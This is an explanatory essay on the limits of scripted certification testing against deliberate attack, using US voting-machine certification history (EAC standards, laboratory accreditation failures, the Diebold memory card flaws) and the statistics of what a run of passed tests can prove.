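# Can scripted sign-off tests establish that a system is safe against attack?

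## What scripted tests, certificates and adversarial conditions are

A sign-off test is one whose result someone uses to decide whether to release, buy or use a system. Voting machines, security products and now AI models go through such tests. Typically, a laboratory follows a written plan and records the results, and a certification body checks the record against a published standard before granting a certificate. This is a sensible way to catch unintended faults, such as a wrong formula or a badly printed form. It is much less clear how far people can rely on the certificate when someone may deliberately try to make the system fail.

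Suppose officials test a ballot scanner before an election. They mark a deck of 100 paper ballots, 60 for one candidate and 40 for another, feed the deck through the scanner and compare the printed totals with 60 and 40. If the totals match, the officials know that the scanner counted the deck correctly. But they want to know whether it will count the election correctly even if an attacker gets hold of its removable memory card and alters the contents.

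The deck and the card are both real. Under the Connecticut Administrative Code's *Inspection and test voting the voting tabulator*, registrars must test every programmed memory card with sample ballots by the tenth day before an election, to check, among other things, that the card's information is accurate and that the machine tallies correctly. According to UConn Today's *VoTeR Center Audits Election Technology*, election staff would insert the card, switch to pre-election mode, feed in ballots they had filled out by hand, compare the tallies, and then reset the card to election mode, which sets every count to zero. The card is the sensitive part. Davtyan, Kentros and colleagues, in *Pre-Election Testing and Post-Election Audit of Optical Scan Voting Terminal Memory Cards*, describe it as the electronic counterpart of a ballot box. It holds the vote counters, the ballot layout with each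 candidate's position, and a small program that prints the results.

### Scripted and unscripted testing

Running the prepared deck is a scripted test. *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* provides a useful set of definitions. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued this nonbinding guidance in February 2026 for companies that make medical devices. It covers software that helps run a production line or its quality records, not the software inside a device.

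In scripted testing, testers write the test cases beforehand, and a person or an automated tool then carries them out. The most complete scripted tests have stated objectives, a step-by-step procedure, an expected result for each case and, where appropriate, an independent reviewer who approves the plan. The ballot deck is a good example because the steps, the marks and the expected results of 60 and 40 all exist before anyone switches the scanner on.

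In unscripted testing, the tester does not follow written instructions in a test case. The FDA distinguishes several kinds. Scenario testing works through sequences of interactions between the system and other systems, including users. A tester might open the polls on the scanner, feed in some ballots, cut the power, restart it, and check whether the count survives. In error guessing, the tester checks the system for past failures known from experience or from a database of defects. Someone who has seen other scanners jam on folded ballots would try folded ballots on this one. Exploratory testing is the least structured. The tester invents and runs tests on the spot, using each result to choose what to try next. The aim is to find hidden properties of the system, including accidental uses that its designers never anticipated.

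Error guessing and exploratory testing both draw on the tester's experience, and the FDA notes that experience-based testing can include attacks aimed at security problems. Such testing can also be quite formal. The FDA expects exploratory testing to have high-level objectives with pass/fail criteria, and for every kind of testing it recommends a record of who tested what, when, which problems came up, and whether the software is acceptable for its intended use. An unscripted test has no procedure to follow, so a second tester cannot simply repeat the first one's work.

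### Conformance testing and penetration testing

Whether a test follows a script concerns the tester's method, which is separate from what the test is meant to find out. The US Election Assistance Commission (EAC), the federal agency that certifies voting systems, distinguishes two kinds of test by their purpose. Its memo to state and local election officials (EAC, 2026) describes penetration testing as an exercise in which specialists attack a voting system under controlled conditions to find its weak points. Conformance testing "checks whether the system meets the Voluntary Voting System Guidelines (VVSG) requirements". The EAC's *Certified Voting Systems* (2026) describes the VVSG as a set of specifications and requirements for basic functionality, accessibility and security.

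Conformance testing is often scripted, because a laboratory knows the requirements in advance and can write test cases for them. Penetration testing is often unscripted, because an intruder's next move depends on what the last one turned up. But a penetration tester who runs the same fixed list of known attacks on every product is also following a script.

American voting systems must undergo penetration testing as well as conformance testing to be certified. According to the EAC's memo, the agency has required a penetration test of every system submitted since late 2022, and Congress has now made this law in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026. The requirement improves the evidence, but a penetration test has an agreed scope and a limited time. If the testers fail to get in, that shows only that one team did not succeed with the time and access it had.

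### Adversarial conditions and the threat model

Adversarial conditions are those in which someone chooses a system's inputs or circumstances to make it fail. Most risk analysis covers other kinds of conditions. The FDA, for instance, asks manufacturers to consider failures that are reasonably foreseeable, even if unlikely, such as a power outage. An attacker can target the scanner in the one precinct where the race is close and the staff are careless, while a power outage during an election would hit that precinct only by chance.

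Nobody can defend a machine against an opponent with unlimited powers, so a security claim needs a threat model, a written assumption about what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Wagner, Jefferson and Bishop (2006) wrote one in *Security Analysis of the Diebold AccuBasic Interpreter*, after California's Secretary of State asked them to examine a scanner's memory cards. Connecticut used the same scanner model and firmware version. Their assumed attacker wants to change the result without anyone noticing, or perhaps just to disrupt the election. He knows every detail of the system, including the source code, because code is almost impossible to keep secret from a determined opponent. He can take a memory card, change anything on it and put it into a machine. He has no inside help, no passwords or cryptographic keys, and no access to the central election computer or the paper ballots.

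Wagner and his co-authors found that this attacker could change the scanner's results, and that only a recount of the paper ballots would reveal the change. They also found 16 bugs in the part of the scanner's software that runs the small program on the card, and an attacker could use them to take complete control of the machine. The bugs have no effect unless someone tampers with the card, so they "would not be discovered by any amount of functionality testing".

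When the officials ran the deck of ballots, they varied the ballots but left the card as the vendor's software had written it. An attacker changes the card instead, so a deck of 10,000 ballots would have tested the counting more thoroughly but been no more likely to reach the faulty code. A test run on Tuesday also cannot detect what an attacker does to the card on Wednesday.

A small change in the threat model can reverse the verdict. Diebold's touchscreen machine, the AV-TSx, shared most of the bugs, but its designers had protected the important contents of its card with a digital signature, so the machine would detect changes made by anyone without the signing key. Wagner and colleagues concluded that the signature would defeat every attack they described, as long as officials replaced the default key. That key was the same in every AV-TSx in the country, and a well-known research paper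 had printed it two and a half years earlier. Where officials had kept it, the signature protected the machine only against attackers who had not read the paper.

### Three readings of a certificate

People may take a certificate to mean that the system passed a set of tests, that it meets a standard, or that no attacker within a given threat model can make it fail. Each of these claims needs more support than the one before it.

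The claim that the system passed these tests is about past results on particular machines, software versions and data, and a laboratory can vouch for it directly. In *Hart InterCivic Verity Vanguard 1.0 Voting System Test Report*, which covers nearly a year of work by the laboratory SLI Compliance, Santos (2025) warns that the results "relate only to the items tested" and that results in other environments may vary. In the scanner example, the corresponding claim is that 100 ballots came out as 60 and 40 on this day, with this card.

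Claiming that a system meets a standard goes further than claiming that it passed particular tests. A standard contains general requirements, for instance that a scanner count valid marks correctly, and a laboratory can try only some of the cases that fall under each. Concluding that the system meets a requirement therefore takes judgement about whether the cases were well chosen, along with other evidence such as a review of the source code. The EAC makes this broader claim. Its *Certificate of Conformance Hart Verity Vanguard 1.0* (2026) certifies that an accredited laboratory evaluated the system for conformance to VVSG 2.0, and it covers only one version in its evaluated configuration. When the manufacturer changed the product, it needed a new certificate. The EAC's *Certificate of Conformance Hart Verity Vanguard 1.1* (2026) again states that certification is not, among other things,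 a federal warranty, a substitute for state or local testing, or "a determination that the system is ready for use in an election".

The claim about attackers differs because it covers everything an attacker might do. Let *T* be the set of test cases and *A* the set of actions open to an attacker under the threat model. Passing the tests shows that the system does not fail for any case in *T*, but security within the threat model requires that it not fail for any action in *A*. The scanner's card stores 128 kilobytes, or 1,048,576 bits, so an attacker who can write to it freely can choose from 2^1,048,576 possible contents, a number with more than 315,000 digits. The officials' deck started from one of them. Statistical arguments from a passed sample do not by themselves extend the result from *T* to *A*, because they assume that the cases met in use resemble the sample, and an attacker has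 good reason to choose cases that do not.

Someone might still establish the claim about attackers without trying every card, by relying on the touchscreen's signature. If the machine rejects any card without a valid signature, and the attacker cannot forge one, then the machine will reject every altered card. But this is an argument from the design, and it holds only if the key stays secret and the code that checks the signature is correct. Passing a test deck adds almost no support to it. Meeting a standard adds some, since the VVSG include security requirements, but only as far as the people who wrote the requirements foresaw the attack.

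### The case for scripts

Certification bodies still have good reasons to rely on scripts. A script is repeatable, so when two runs differ, the cause is the machine or its surroundings, not the tester's choice of what to try. Scripts also make products comparable. Santos's references include a numbered edition of test assertions for VVSG 2.0, which another laboratory can apply to a competing machine. An afternoon of exploratory testing on each of two scanners allows no such comparison, because differences in the results may come from the testers' skill.

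Scripts are also open to audit. In the EAC's *Approval of VotingWorks VxSuite 4.0 Test Report* (2026), the agency explains that it judges whether testing was sufficient by reviewing the test plan, the test cases, the artifacts they produced and the report. An official who was not in the room can do this only if somebody wrote the cases down. (The public often cannot do it at all: Santos marks the test suites for the Hart system as proprietary.)

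Scripted tests can also catch faults that come back. Software changes constantly, and a programmer who fixes one function may break another that used to work. Once a team has found a fault, it can write a test for it and rerun that test after every later change with very little effort. One of the FDA's examples is a tool that turns a user's actions into test scripts, so that a manufacturer can automatically test later changes to the interface. Human testers would find this repetition tedious and eventually skip it.

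Scripts can help even against attackers, if the people who write them have attackers in mind. Davtyan and colleagues audited Connecticut's memory cards by copying the contents of each card and comparing the copy with a reference image that they had built independently. This check is scripted and automated as far as possible, and it examines the part of the system that the attacker in the example targets. The auditors wrote new firmware to read the cards, partly because they could not tell whether the scanner's original firmware would copy a card faithfully (it did in fact drop two byte values). The VoTeR Center (2023), the University of Connecticut group behind the audits, compares reliance on the vendor's own test methods to self-auditing in finance and considers it just as inadmissible. The ballot deck's weakness therefore comes less from being scripted than from what it varies and whom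 testers must trust when they use it. The card comparison has limits too, because it assumes that everything specific to the election is on the card and cannot catch changes made after the auditors copy it.

The FDA suggests that manufacturers consider scripted testing, or a hybrid of scripted and unscripted testing, for functions whose failure could foreseeably compromise safety. It reasons that higher risk calls for more objective evidence, and that scripts produce evidence others can check. This does not imply that scripts find more faults. The FDA allows that unscripted testing "may be better suited" even to some high-risk functions, and that scripts may be more efficient for some low-risk ones.

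It also warns that "software testing alone is often insufficient" to show that software is fit for its intended use, and recommends that manufacturers work to prevent defects during development. Wagner and his co-authors found the scanner's 16 bugs by reading its source code line by line. They judged that each could be fixed by changing only a couple of lines, and similarly thought that a more rigorous way of writing the software would probably have prevented the bugs.

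## How test scripts and records become an approval

Before officials can buy an American voting system as a certified product, the manufacturer builds it, a private laboratory tests it, and the EAC checks the laboratory's plan and report and decides whether to certify it. Most states then require their own examination, though in many this mostly confirms that the federal one took place. Each party works largely from the previous party's documents, so a requirement left out early may never be restored.

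### The standard

Laboratories test mainly for what a standard requires. Mark Skall, who headed software conformance testing at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explained this to Congress at a hearing published as the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Certification and Testing of Electronic Voting Systems* (2007). He compared the process to a three-legged stool that falls over if the standard, the tests or the voting system fails.

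The Federal Election Commission issued voting standards in 1990 and 2002, and the EAC followed with VVSG 1.0 in 2005 and VVSG 1.1 in 2015. According to CITP Blog's *New Voting Machine Purchases Should Be VVSG 2.0 Certified* (2026), published by a Princeton research centre, all four required very little security, and even the 2015 version did not require modern security engineering. A laboratory could run every test these standards required and still approve a machine that was easy to hack.

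The EAC adopted VVSG 2.0 in February 2021. The EAC's *VVSG 1.0 vs. VVSG 2.0* lists additions such as multi-factor authentication, software integrity checks, and isolation from outside networks. The new standard also requires software independence, which means an undetected fault in the software cannot cause an undetectable change in the election's outcome. Manufacturers typically achieve this with paper ballots that officials can audit. VVSG 1.0 allowed software independence but did not require it.

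Every new system must now meet VVSG 2.0. Under the EAC's *VVSG Lifecycle Policy* (2023), the agency stops accepting new systems under an old standard twelve months after it accredits the first laboratory for the new one. The EAC's *Voluntary Voting System Guidelines (VVSG) Migration* (2025) gives the cut-off as 15 November 2023. The EAC (2025) announced the first certificate under VVSG 2.0, for Hart's Verity Vanguard 1.0, in July 2025, more than four years after the commissioners adopted the standard.

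Systems approved under older standards keep their certificates, and election offices can still buy them where state law allows. Manufacturers may change these systems only to patch a security hole, fix a reported fault, replace an off-the-shelf part that has reached the end of its life, follow a change in local rules, or add components that meet the current standard. Only a vote of the EAC's commissioners can decertify a system. Under *NOC 26-01* (2026), the agency takes a system off its active list once nobody uses or supports it, but its certification remains valid.

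The EAC also assures officials that all its certified systems, including those under VVSG 1.0 and 1.1, "are secure". That is a claim about attackers, and a certificate gives it little support if the underlying standard had few security requirements. CITP Blog disagrees with the EAC and advises states to buy only systems that meet VVSG 2.0. The post's author initially doubted that a new standard would make machines more secure, but was encouraged by a 2025 Texas examination.

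A newer version, VVSG 2.1, was still under review in October 2026, according to *Voluntary Voting System Guidelines (VVSG) Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from ES&S, a major manufacturer. *Despite Trump’s efforts to kneecap it, a key federal election agency* (Stella, 2026) reports that President Trump fired the agency's commissioners in July 2026, though the agency has kept up much of its core work. The staff can still draft a new standard, but only a quorum of commissioners can adopt it.

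### From a requirement to a test report

Standards use general terms, so somebody has to turn each requirement into something a tester can try. For instance, federal law requires a voting system to notify voters who are about to choose more candidates than a contest allows. A tester needs to know what counts as notifying voters, and which kinds of contest and which languages to test. If the test covers only English ballots, the results will still show a pass for the requirement, even though most of the languages went untested.

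In 2007 each laboratory wrote its own tests and kept them private. Skall told the House committee that NIST was developing a public set of tests for all of them to use. Questions still arise about what the VVSG means. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's Testing and Certification Program* (2023) counted 49 requests for interpretation and 26 notices of clarification for earlier versions.

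The inspector general also describes the federal process. The manufacturer registers with the EAC, picks an accredited laboratory, and agrees with it on the fee and the requirements to test against. The laboratory checks that the product is complete and then writes a test plan. The plan must match each requirement to the equipment it concerns and give a reason for treating any requirement as not applicable. EAC staff then spend about two weeks comparing the plan with the VVSG. This comparison matters because testers who follow a plan have little reason to notice what it leaves out.

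After the EAC approves the plan, the laboratory writes step-by-step test cases and runs them, usually with a weekly call to update the agency and the manufacturer. When a test fails, the manufacturer changes the system if necessary and resubmits it. One laboratory's chief executive told Congress that this might happen 50 times. Once the system has passed, the laboratory sends the EAC a report with its recommendation. EAC staff review the report, and the executive director makes the decision. The process can take from six months to more than a year.

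### Voting twice in Los Angeles

*Voting Solutions for All People (VSAP) 4.0 Functional Test Report* (Harvey and Nestico, 2026) shows how a single requirement moves through these steps. It describes tests of Los Angeles County's voting system that the laboratory SLI Compliance ran for the California Secretary of State. California tests against its own standards, but the steps are similar. Voters make their choices on a touchscreen device, which prints a paper ballot for them to check and then drops it into an attached box. Central scanners count the ballots later.

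One item in the report reads "Attempted to vote on the BMD more than once" (a BMD is a ballot-marking device). Harvey and Nestico cite clause 7.5.4.ix of the state's standards next to it. The item is a useful example because a dishonest voter might well try the same thing.

Before running any test, the team had to establish which software it was testing. Staff wiped the computers, compiled the software into what California calls a trusted build, and computed a hash of every piece. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. California gives the hashes to its counties so they can check whether their machines run the software the laboratory tested. Without this check, a state could approve one program while its voters use another. At the 2007 hearing, John Washburn, a software quality consultant, said that ES&S's scanners ran a new version of the counting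 software at every election, and asked how any one version could be the certified one.

The laboratory then staged six mock elections, including a recall and a special election, and the testers tried to vote twice in three of them. Leaving out the other three hardly matters, since the team used the same kind of device throughout. Harvey and Nestico write that the testers completed the steps "with results as noted", but no result appears beside the attempts to vote twice. They also don't explain how the testers made these attempts, or how many times. They do report results for some other tests. For two backup scanners, for example, they state that the team scanned 10% of the ballots in each of several elections and that the results were accurate.

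The device probably refused the second vote. The testers kept a log of anomalies, state-approved personnel guided the work, and a successful double vote would have been a serious finding. But someone with only the report has to infer the pass from the lack of a recorded failure.

A record can contain errors in even simple facts. The report's component list gives the two backup scanners as the Fujitsu fi-7180 and fi-7180PR, but the passage on testing them names the fi-7180PR and the fi-7800. This is probably a typing error, but an official who wanted to know which scanners the laboratory had tested would need to ask.

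Harvey and Nestico make no recommendation about approval because the California Secretary of State directed them not to. Functional testing is one of eight kinds of testing in the Secretary's *Review and Testing for Certification Process Overview* (2025), and security testing is another. The Secretary decides after a public hearing. An official elsewhere who read the functional report as a verdict on the whole system would be relying on an examination that Harvey and Nestico never claimed to have made.

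### Changes after approval

Manufacturers keep changing their systems after approval. They can request an engineering change order for a change that does not materially affect how a system works. In June 2026 the EAC (2026) approved a new power cord for an ES&S device in a single order covering 17 certified versions. Repeating a year of tests for a power cord would be excessive, so someone has to judge which changes are minor. If they judge wrongly, a material change enters service untested under an old certificate. Larger changes require new tests. Hart applied in August 2025 for certification of a modified Verity Vanguard and received it in June 2026.

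The EAC has limited means of checking what happens to machines in the field. The inspector general received a complaint that someone had put EAC stickers on equipment the agency had not certified. The agency could contact the manufacturer or the municipalities involved, but it lacked the capacity to check whether this was happening elsewhere.

### Requirements that nobody tested

Before the EAC took over, volunteers from the National Association of State Election Directors (NASED) approved voting systems based on laboratory reports. Many of those reports came from Ciber, an IT services company. Representative Carolyn Maloney said at the 2007 hearing that Ciber had tested the software in an estimated 70% of the voting machines used the previous November.

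Douglas Kellner, co-chair of New York's State Board of Elections, testified about how he came to distrust these approvals. ES&S had asked New York to waive a source code requirement in the 2005 standard. The company argued that the requirement had not changed since 2002, and that its system had been certified under the 2002 standard without meeting it. Kellner asked the NASED officials how that was possible. They replied that Ciber had recommended certification and that its report contained no sign of a problem. According to Kellner, Ciber had never tested whether the system met the requirement and had never reported the omission.

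He also said that Diebold's optical scanners had been certified under the 2002 standard even though Ciber had tested none of the standard's security requirements. He concluded that certification under that standard was "meaningless".

Washburn also pointed out that the 1990 and 2002 standards both banned interpreted code, meaning a program that another piece of software reads and carries out as it runs. Diebold's systems used it anyway, including in the small program on the scanner's memory card. A laboratory that enforced the ban would have rejected that part of the design without needing to find any of the 16 bugs that Wagner and his co-authors reported.

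Nobody ever settled whether these systems violated the standard. The scanner study's first author, David Wagner, told the same hearing that there was a credible argument that one vendor's machines did, but that no one had seriously investigated it. The EAC would not reopen approvals that NASED had granted, and NASED stayed silent. A finding against the machines would also have put the local officials who had already bought them in a difficult position.

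### Ciber's accreditation

In July 2006 the EAC started an interim programme so that states could get software changes approved before the November election, and it assessed the three laboratories that NASED had used. Wyle and SysTest received interim accreditation that August, but Ciber did not. Wilkey (2007), then the EAC's executive director, recounts what followed in *Approval to Terminate the Review of CIBER’s application*, a memo to the commissioners.

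The assessment found deficiencies in Ciber's management, procedures and policies. Maloney quoted its finding that Ciber's reports gave "limited or no descriptions of the testing performed". On 15 September 2006 Wilkey wrote to the company with a list of conditions. Ciber had to develop its own standardised tests and stop relying on test plans suggested by manufacturers. It also had to put quality controls in place, including a way to confirm that it had performed all the required tests. Without that confirmation, a reader of a Ciber report had no good way to tell whether the system had met a requirement or the laboratory had skipped the test.

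An assessor returned in December and found significant improvements, but also several problems that Ciber had not addressed. Ciber replied in January 2007 but answered some points with "TBD". The EAC gave it 30 days to resolve the remaining problems, and Ciber sent a large set of documents in late February.

The EAC's assessor was still reviewing them on 1 May, when Wyle announced that it had hired two former Ciber employees. One had led Ciber's testing of voting systems for about ten years. The EAC asked Ciber to explain the change in personnel. On 7 June Wilkey recommended that the commissioners end the review, and Ciber's interim application went no further.

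Mac Slingerlend, Ciber's chief executive, had defended the company at the hearing a month earlier. He blamed the documentation, not the testing. He said the man who led the work knew the systems and the vendors very well but was "like a cook that doesn't have recipes". Slingerlend insisted that Ciber had tested everything in the 2002 standard, and suggested that the standard itself might have been inadequate. He also complained that the EAC was short of staff and slow to respond, and that it had moved from the 2002 to the 2005 standard partway through its assessment.

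The defence is right that the 2002 standard was weak and that the EAC took months to review Ciber's documents. But it fails on the most important point, whether Ciber could show what it had tested. When Maloney asked whether Ciber had reviewed the ES&S source code against the 2002 standard, the vice president sitting beside Slingerlend said he would have to ask the technical staff. Ciber may have run every test, but the states that relied on its reports had no way to know, and much of the knowledge of what the company had done was in the head of a man who now worked for a competitor.

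Ciber eventually gained accreditation through the full programme. The EAC's *Commission Accredits Fifth Voting System Test Lab* (2008) announced the decision that October, after NIST recommended the company. The commissioners attached conditions, including on-site observation of Ciber's testing.

### Accreditation and its limits

Full accreditation has two stages. NIST's National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program (NVLAP) assesses a laboratory's technical competence, and NIST then recommends it to the EAC. The EAC examines matters such as conflicts of interest, record-keeping and financial stability before its commissioners vote on accreditation. NVLAP renews its accreditation every year and normally reassesses each laboratory every two years.

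SysTest was among the first laboratories to go through this process, in 2007, but NVLAP later found problems there too. Route Fifty's *Lab certifying voting equipment failed to meet requirements* describes an August 2008 letter in which NVLAP reported that unqualified staff had carried out some of SysTest's tests. The laboratory had also failed to document and validate its test methods to NVLAP's satisfaction.

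The EAC had raised a different concern a month earlier, that SysTest was "allowing and inviting manufacturers to play an inappropriate role" in developing test plans. It cited an email in which the laboratory seemed to rely too heavily on ES&S for the plan to test an ES&S system and to treat certification as the goal. SysTest denied any impropriety and said it wrote its plans independently. In its August letter, NVLAP left the accreditation in place but required federal observers to monitor the laboratory's tests on site. It suspended the accreditation in late October.

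Accreditation had therefore not prevented faults like Ciber's, but the reviews did catch them. NVLAP discovered the unqualified testers during an on-site assessment. NASED's volunteers, who had no federal money, would have struggled to do the same.

By 2023 the programme seemed much improved, and the inspector general called it "robust", noting that a laboratory must meet hundreds of requirements. But the auditors heard that the EAC was inconsistent in how it evaluated systems and how much detail it expected in test plans and reports. They warned that errors are harder to catch when only one member of a small team reviews a submission. NVLAP and the EAC both sent teams to assess the same laboratories against some of the same documents, but NVLAP's application terms prevented it from sharing its results. The EAC accepted all seven of the audit's recommendations, including one to carry out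 its first formal risk assessment of the programme.

"Robust" is a judgment about the process. The auditors set out to describe how laboratories earn accreditation and systems earn certification, using documents, interviews and visits to the two accredited laboratories. They did not try to measure how many faults the laboratories miss.

### Who pays the tester

Manufacturers choose and directly pay the laboratory that tests their product, so a laboratory that depends on them for future business has reason to avoid disappointing them. Wagner told the 2007 hearing that this arrangement gives laboratories a "perverse incentive" to put the vendor's interests above the public's. Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, made the same point.

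Both men favoured having manufacturers pay the EAC, which would then choose and hire the laboratory. Even Slingerlend had no objection to this, and a bill then before Congress, H.R. 811, contained a version of it. Donetta Davidson, who chaired the EAC, agreed that the existing arrangement was a conflict of interest and suggested that the agency might assign laboratories by lot.

The arrangement has nonetheless survived. The inspector general reported in 2023 that the EAC still had no legal authority to collect money from manufacturers for testing. Some manufacturers told the auditors that they chose a laboratory for its cost, its availability or an existing relationship, or because it already had their equipment on site. These are ordinary business reasons, not evidence of corruption. The rules also forbid manufacturers from taking part in the testing, and the EAC approves every test plan.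 But the case for reform does not require proof that a laboratory has sold a passing result. A laboratory that wants repeat business may resolve doubtful points in the manufacturer's favour without anyone intending to cheat, and an outsider reading the report would find this very hard to detect.

California already uses much of the proposed remedy. Its Secretary of State requires the applicant to put money into an escrow account, invites bids from laboratories, and awards the contract, so a laboratory that wants to be hired again has to satisfy the state. The applicant still helps to develop the test plan, which leaves the manufacturer some influence. Some of that may be unavoidable, since the manufacturer knows the product best.

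### What better laboratories cannot cure

Many of the failures in this history happened because laboratories carried out the testing poorly. Readers could not tell from Ciber's reports which tests it had run, SysTest used unqualified staff, and by Kellner's account systems won certification against requirements that nobody had checked. Laboratories can fix all of these problems by training their testers, matching every requirement to a test, recording every result, and letting someone independent inspect the records.

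If a laboratory did all this without a mistake, its report in Los Angeles would give a clear result for each attempt the testers made to vote twice, along with the method they used. Officials would know that those methods had failed, but not whether a voter with a cleverer method could succeed.

The same applies to the defences that testers look for. Harvey and Nestico report that the team verified that the system uses off-the-shelf protection against viruses, worms, Trojan horses and logic bombs, as clause 7.4.2 of the state's standards requires. A tester can complete this check by confirming that the protection is installed, but that does not show whether it would stop a virus written for this particular system.

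Norden told the House committee that laboratories tested "under normal conditions to satisfy a check list", whereas good security testing tries to ensure that a system does not fail when someone attacks or misuses it. He wanted independent experts to search for weaknesses without a fixed list. Federal law now requires penetration tests, which are based on this idea. Skall also supported open-ended testing, but he warned that no test could prove that software works correctly or that nobody has broken into it, and that more thorough tests would only give people more confidence.

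Wagner saw this as a reason to depend less on the tests. With a paperless machine, one overlooked flaw could change an election without leaving a trace, so the laboratory had to be perfect, which he thought was unreasonable to expect of anyone. Paper records that voters have checked, together with routine audits, give officials a second way to find out whether the software counted correctly. Because audits happen only after the votes are in, Wagner still wanted laboratories to weed out bad machines beforehand.

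## What a set of passed tests proves

Even a laboratory that makes no mistakes can run only some of the possible tests. If a ballot scanner passes every test it is given, the results show only that it handled those inputs correctly. One failure would disprove the claim that no input makes the scanner fail, but to prove it, testers would have to cover every input that matters.

The tests would also have to cover every state the scanner might be in when the input arrives. Suppose the programmers stored each candidate's total in 16 bits. The total could then go no higher than 65,535, and one more vote would send it back to zero. Testers could feed in every possible ballot, restarting the machine each time, and never see this happen.

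The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra gave the best-known statement of this asymmetry in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970): people can use tests "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". He drew this conclusion from a hardware example, a computer at his university that could multiply two 27-bit integers. One multiplication took only tens of microseconds, but there are 2^54 possible pairs, and trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years.

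The multiplier would perform only a negligible fraction of those multiplications in its lifetime, but its users needed all of them to be right because nobody knew in advance which ones would come up. Testing a sample could miss whole classes of critical cases, so Dijkstra concluded that the only hope was to stop treating the multiplier as a black box and reason about its internal structure.

Dijkstra was writing about proof, but passed tests can support a weaker claim about how often a system fails. How strongly they support it is easy to calculate.

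### What 300 passes show

Let *p* be the chance that the system fails in one use. Suppose testers draw *n* cases independently from the mix of cases that the system will meet in real use, and that *p* stays the same throughout. Each test passes with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them pass with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5% and solve for *p*:

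(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n*.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. The result is called the 95% upper confidence limit. If the true failure rate were above it, a clean record would turn up less than 5% of the time. (This is not quite the same as a 95% probability that the rate is below the limit, which would also depend on what one believed before testing.)

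For 300 tests the limit is 0.99%. Suppose a county picks 300 cast ballots at random, and the scanner reads them all correctly. If the county then scans a million similar ballots, its test result is still compatible with nearly 10,000 misread ballots. The true number may well be zero, but 300 passes cannot establish that. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about 3 million tests without a failure.

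The calculation also requires the sample to resemble real use. The deck of 100 ballots that officials mark before an election does not, because officials choose the marks and make them neatly. Voters circle names, make faint marks and change their minds, so testing with the deck gives little information about how often the scanner misreads their ballots.

### Very low failure rates

Some systems need failure rates far below one in a million. According to Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, the most frequently quoted requirement is for civil aircraft, which should have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion operating hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

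Testing cannot show that a system has only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Butler and Finelli (1993) work through this case in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Such a system would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the expected wait for the first failure to 114 years, but these systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

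Littlewood and Strigini get a similar result by asking what an observer should believe after a run without failures. If the observer starts with no idea of the failure rate and sees *t* hours without a failure, the chance of at least *s* more is *t*/(*t* + *s*). After 1,000 failure-free hours, there is a 50% chance of another 1,000. To have a 50% chance of a billion failure-free hours, the observer must first see a billion. A stronger conclusion requires strong grounds for confidence before the test. In one of the paper's examples, an observer who wants a 50% chance of a million failure-free hours after testing for only a thousand must, in effect, have believed in the million hours from the start.

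Engineers can try to estimate a program's reliability by tracking how it improves as they remove bugs, then extrapolating. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which a program's failure rate fell from 98% per input after one repair to 0.08% after six. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the target for a ten-hour mission, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The trend may also not continue, because a repair can introduce a worse fault than the one it fixes. Littlewood and Strigini think the only way to rule this out is to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure. A manufacturer that fixes its voting system and resubmits it therefore cannot simply carry over the earlier version's clean results.

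Another idea is to have separate teams write the same program and let the versions vote. If each version failed independently once in a million runs, two would almost never fail together. But in an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, researchers ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that different programmers get the same inputs wrong because some inputs are harder than others.

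Systems that act rarely and are quick to test can be exceptions. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system received one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, testers could check the ten-hour target in about 16 months. They doubt that this helps often, because systems that act rarely usually take longer to process each input, and someone has to check every answer. Ashmore (2014) is more hopeful, arguing in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

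The alternative is to require less reliability from the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines under which engineers must never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. By the 3/*n* rule, supporting that figure would take about 30,000 tests without a failure, which is feasible. Other safety mechanisms in the plant must then provide the remaining protection.

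Very reliable software can still exist. American telephone switches were reportedly down for no more than three minutes a year, at least until a large outage in January 1990. But that evidence came from running many copies of the software, and a certification body has to decide before anyone has done that.

### Random inputs and chosen inputs

So far nobody has been trying to make the system fail. Suppose now that a program reads a four-byte number, which can take 2^32 values, or about 4.3 billion, and that exactly one of them makes the program fail. A laboratory runs a million tests with numbers picked at random. The chance that it finds the bad one is

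1 − (1 − 2^−32)^1,000,000, or about 0.02%.

The program will almost certainly pass, and the laboratory can report a failure rate below three in a million. This is correct, since the true rate for random numbers is one in 4.3 billion. Customers who enter numbers at random will probably never see the program fail, but an attacker who knows the bad number can make it fail every time.

He could find out by reading the source code, as Wagner and his co-authors did with the ballot scanner, or by paying somebody who has read it. He could also buy a copy of the program and try every number, which would take at most 50 days at a thousand tries a second.

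The 3/*n* limit does not apply to an attacker because a failure rate depends on how people use the system as well as on the system itself. If *D* is the probability distribution of inputs in ordinary use, the failure rate is the total probability that *D* gives to inputs that cause a failure. Random tests drawn from *D* put a limit on that total. But if an attacker can find and use even one input that causes a failure, he can send only that input, and the failure rate becomes 100% however small it was under *D*.

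A failure rate measured in one setting is hard to apply to another, even without an attacker deliberately changing the conditions. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system may be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that there was no known way to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in a different one.

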